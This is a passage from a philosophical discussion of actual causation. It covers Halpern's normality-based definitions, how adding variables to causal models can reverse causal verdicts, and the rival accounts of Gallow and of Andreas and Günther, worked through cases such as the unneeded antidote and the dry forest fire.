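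These equations are the same as those for the assassin with a backup. The assassin's restraint corresponds to his poisoning in that case, and the antidote corresponds to the backup's readiness. So the assassin's restraint is a cause of the survival on the plain definition, which fits the natural remark that the victim survived because the assassin changed his mind.

Adding the normality order to this better model gives a worse result. The restraint has two witnesses. In the first, no variable violates its equation, and there is poison but no antidote. This witness is less typical than the actual world in one respect and more typical in another, so the two are incomparable. In the second, the antidote is in the poisoned coffee but fails to work, which is even less normal. The exclusion rule therefore removes the restraint from the causes, and again, on this account, nothing anyone did caused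 the victim to survive.

Extra variables also help in cases where normality doesn't. In an example Halpern takes from Wolfgang Spohn, a switch connects a lamp to one of two batteries. Both are charged, the switch points right, and the lamp is on. The 2005 definition counts the idle left battery as a cause, because the lamp would depend on it if the switch pointed left. Normality can't exclude that witness, since all the arrangements seem equally normal. Adding a variable for whether the left circuit is powering the lamp excludes the battery as a cause, in the same way that PN excludes the antidote.

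Nappo offers a case meant to defeat both repairs. A hidden partition across a field would stop Suzy's ball from reaching Billy, but Billy's dog leaps up and catches the ball first. The partition and the leap are both unusual, so the world with neither is more normal than the actual one, and both count as causes of Billy's not getting the ball. Nappo claims that the verdict stays the same when we add variables for whether the ball is in the dog's mouth and whether it hits the partition, but in that model the partition is not a cause. To make the outcome depend on the partition, we have to remove the dog's leap, and if we then restore the fact that the ball never hit the partition, Billy gets the ball, so AC2(b) fails.

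Halpern leaves open whether adding variables to a model could always replace normality, but suspects that it could not. He calls a model M′ a conservative extension of M if it adds endogenous variables without changing how the old ones depend on each other in any context. He proves that every counterfactual about only the old variables is then true in M′ if and only if it is true in M.

His own lemma implies that new variables can stop a single event X = x from being a cause of φ only if every one of its witnesses gives some other variable a value that it did not actually have. Suppose instead that one witness holds the variables in W at their actual values. The counterfactual that φ would be false under this witness mentions only old variables, so it stays true in every conservative extension. AC2(b) holds automatically for actual values, so X = x remains a cause however many variables we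 add.

The unneeded antidote, the idle battery and the partition all meet this condition. The oxygen in an ordinary room does not, because the fire simply depends on it. The assistant who took a pen does not meet it either, and neither does the antidote in the staged poisoning, where it did neutralise a poison and the witness holds that poison fixed.

In these cases, someone who rejects normality has to either leave variables out of the model or accept the extra causes. In Nappo's example, some plants die after neither a gardener nor the Queen waters them. A modeller can leave the Queen out, but Nappo notes that judging her irrelevant already takes a view of what is normal. If she stays in, her inaction is a cause of the plants' death, and Blanchard and Schaffer would have to say, as Lewis does, that only bias or convention stops us from mentioning it. So better models remove much of the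 reason that the antidote case gave for changing what counts as a cause, and most of the remaining cases are ones that Mill, Lewis and Hall never regarded as a problem.

Halpern still thinks normality is useful, and he illustrates this with an election discussed by Livengood. In an overwhelmingly Republican district, Jack and Jill both stay at home. Jack would normally have voted Republican but knew his vote wasn't needed, while Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted by the process. On the 2005 definition, both abstentions are causes of the Republican win, because each could have been decisive if enough other voters had switched sides. Halpern says normality makes Jill a cause and not Jack, since voting Democrat is normal for her and very abnormal for him. But Jill's witness also needs many loyal Republicans to vote Democrat. Under the default guideline, this makes the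 witness incomparable with the actual world, so the exclusion rule excludes Jill as a cause too. Grading causes without the exclusion rule gives the result Halpern wants, because the two witnesses need the same defections and Jill's is otherwise more normal.

### How often a verdict can reverse

If adding one variable to a model can stop an event from being a cause, adding another might make it a cause again. Halpern and Hitchcock had already raised this possibility in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. If the verdict kept changing as variables were added, a lawyer could object to any particular model, but a verdict that stopped changing would be a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped.

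In the poisoned coffee example, whether the antidote counts as a cause can keep changing through a series of models, each a conservative extension of the one before. The first model has variables only for the antidote and the victim's survival, and the context settles what everyone else does. The assassin relents, so the victim survives with or without the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause. Adding a variable for the assassin makes the antidote a cause on the 2005 definition, and adding PN reverses this. If the model then includes a second person who could have poisoned the coffee but didn't, the antidote is a cause again, until a further variable records whether it neutralised that person's poison.

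Halpern proves with more abstract variables that, as variables are added to a model, the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate between no and yes infinitely often. His construction works for any two events that both happened but have no influence on each other. He finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but not a real problem. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Halpern argues that few discoveries after that will matter, except in highly abnormal circumstances.

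This observation becomes a theorem under two assumptions about normality. First, the larger model keeps the smaller model's normality comparisons with the actual world. Second, a world is not at least as normal as the actual one if, in that world, a newly added variable departs from the value that its equation gives it in the actual context. Then a single event that is not a cause in the smaller model is not a cause in the larger one, because any new witness would require such a departure and so be inadmissible. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause. In the coffee example, the context makes each would-be poisoner hold back, so worlds in which any of them acts can't serve as witnesses.

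Conjunctions allow one more change. A pair of events can become a cause and then stop being one, but after that it can never become a cause again. In Halpern's example, two scanners record one vote. At first each reading is a cause by itself, so the minimality condition rules out the pair. Adding a variable disqualifies the single readings, which makes the pair a cause, and adding another variable disqualifies the pair.

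The drawback is the second condition, which Halpern admits is "quite a strong one". Suppose a model of the dry forest has variables only for the lightning and the fire, and leaves the arsonist to the context. He drops a match, so the forest burns whether or not lightning strikes, and the lightning is not a cause. If we add a variable for the match, the lightning becomes a cause, and its witness is a night with neither lightning nor a dropped match. The new verdict is better, but the condition rules out the change, because it does not let a night without the arson count as at least as normal as the night with it.

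So the theorem protects verdicts only when whatever the modeller left out was normal. Halpern thinks that what we leave out usually is normal, since we tend not to notice things that are as we expect. This is least likely in an investigation, where people add variables because they have found something unusual.

### Other ways to use a default

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds any such dependence on the model unacceptable. In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, Gallow proposes that if two correct models both contain C and E, then C caused E in one only if it did in the other. Halpern and Hitchcock's account fails this test in the dry forest example, with or without the normality order. Gallow shows that the test also rules out an account that lets a modeller change a background variable only to a value that is more of a default than its actual one. This rule is much like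 the requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world. Removing one variable from a diagram of connected neurons changes whether the account counts one neuron's firing as a cause of another's.

Gallow keeps defaults, but he applies the distinction between defaults and departures from them to particular states and does not rank whole worlds. On his theory, a cause passes deviant behaviour on to its effect. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) includes the same distinction in its rules for following a chain of consequences from a cause to its effects. Without such rules, almost any sequence of consequences would count as a causal process, and one could too easily show that the Cuban missile crisis prevented a war. Putting the distinction inside the definition deals with the changing verdicts but does not answer Nappo's question, since somebody still has to say which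 setting of a random switch is the default.

In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther treat Gallow's theory as the strongest competitor to their own. The first version of their 2022 definition uses no defaults. It tests whether adding the cause to a model stripped of information determines the effect, and adding the cause must still determine the effect when one fixes any of the other variables at their actual values.

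In the model with three variables, the unneeded antidote passes this test just as the match does in the dry forest. When PN is added, the antidote fails it. If we remove all information about what happened and then add the antidote, survival is still certain, because either there was no poison or the antidote neutralised it. But if we also hold fixed the fact that no poison was neutralised, survival depends on whether there was any poison, which is now unknown. The definition therefore needs the same extra variable as the plain 2005 definition to avoid counting the antidote as a cause. It also counts the oxygen as much a cause of the fire as the match, and leaves the choice between them to pragmatics.
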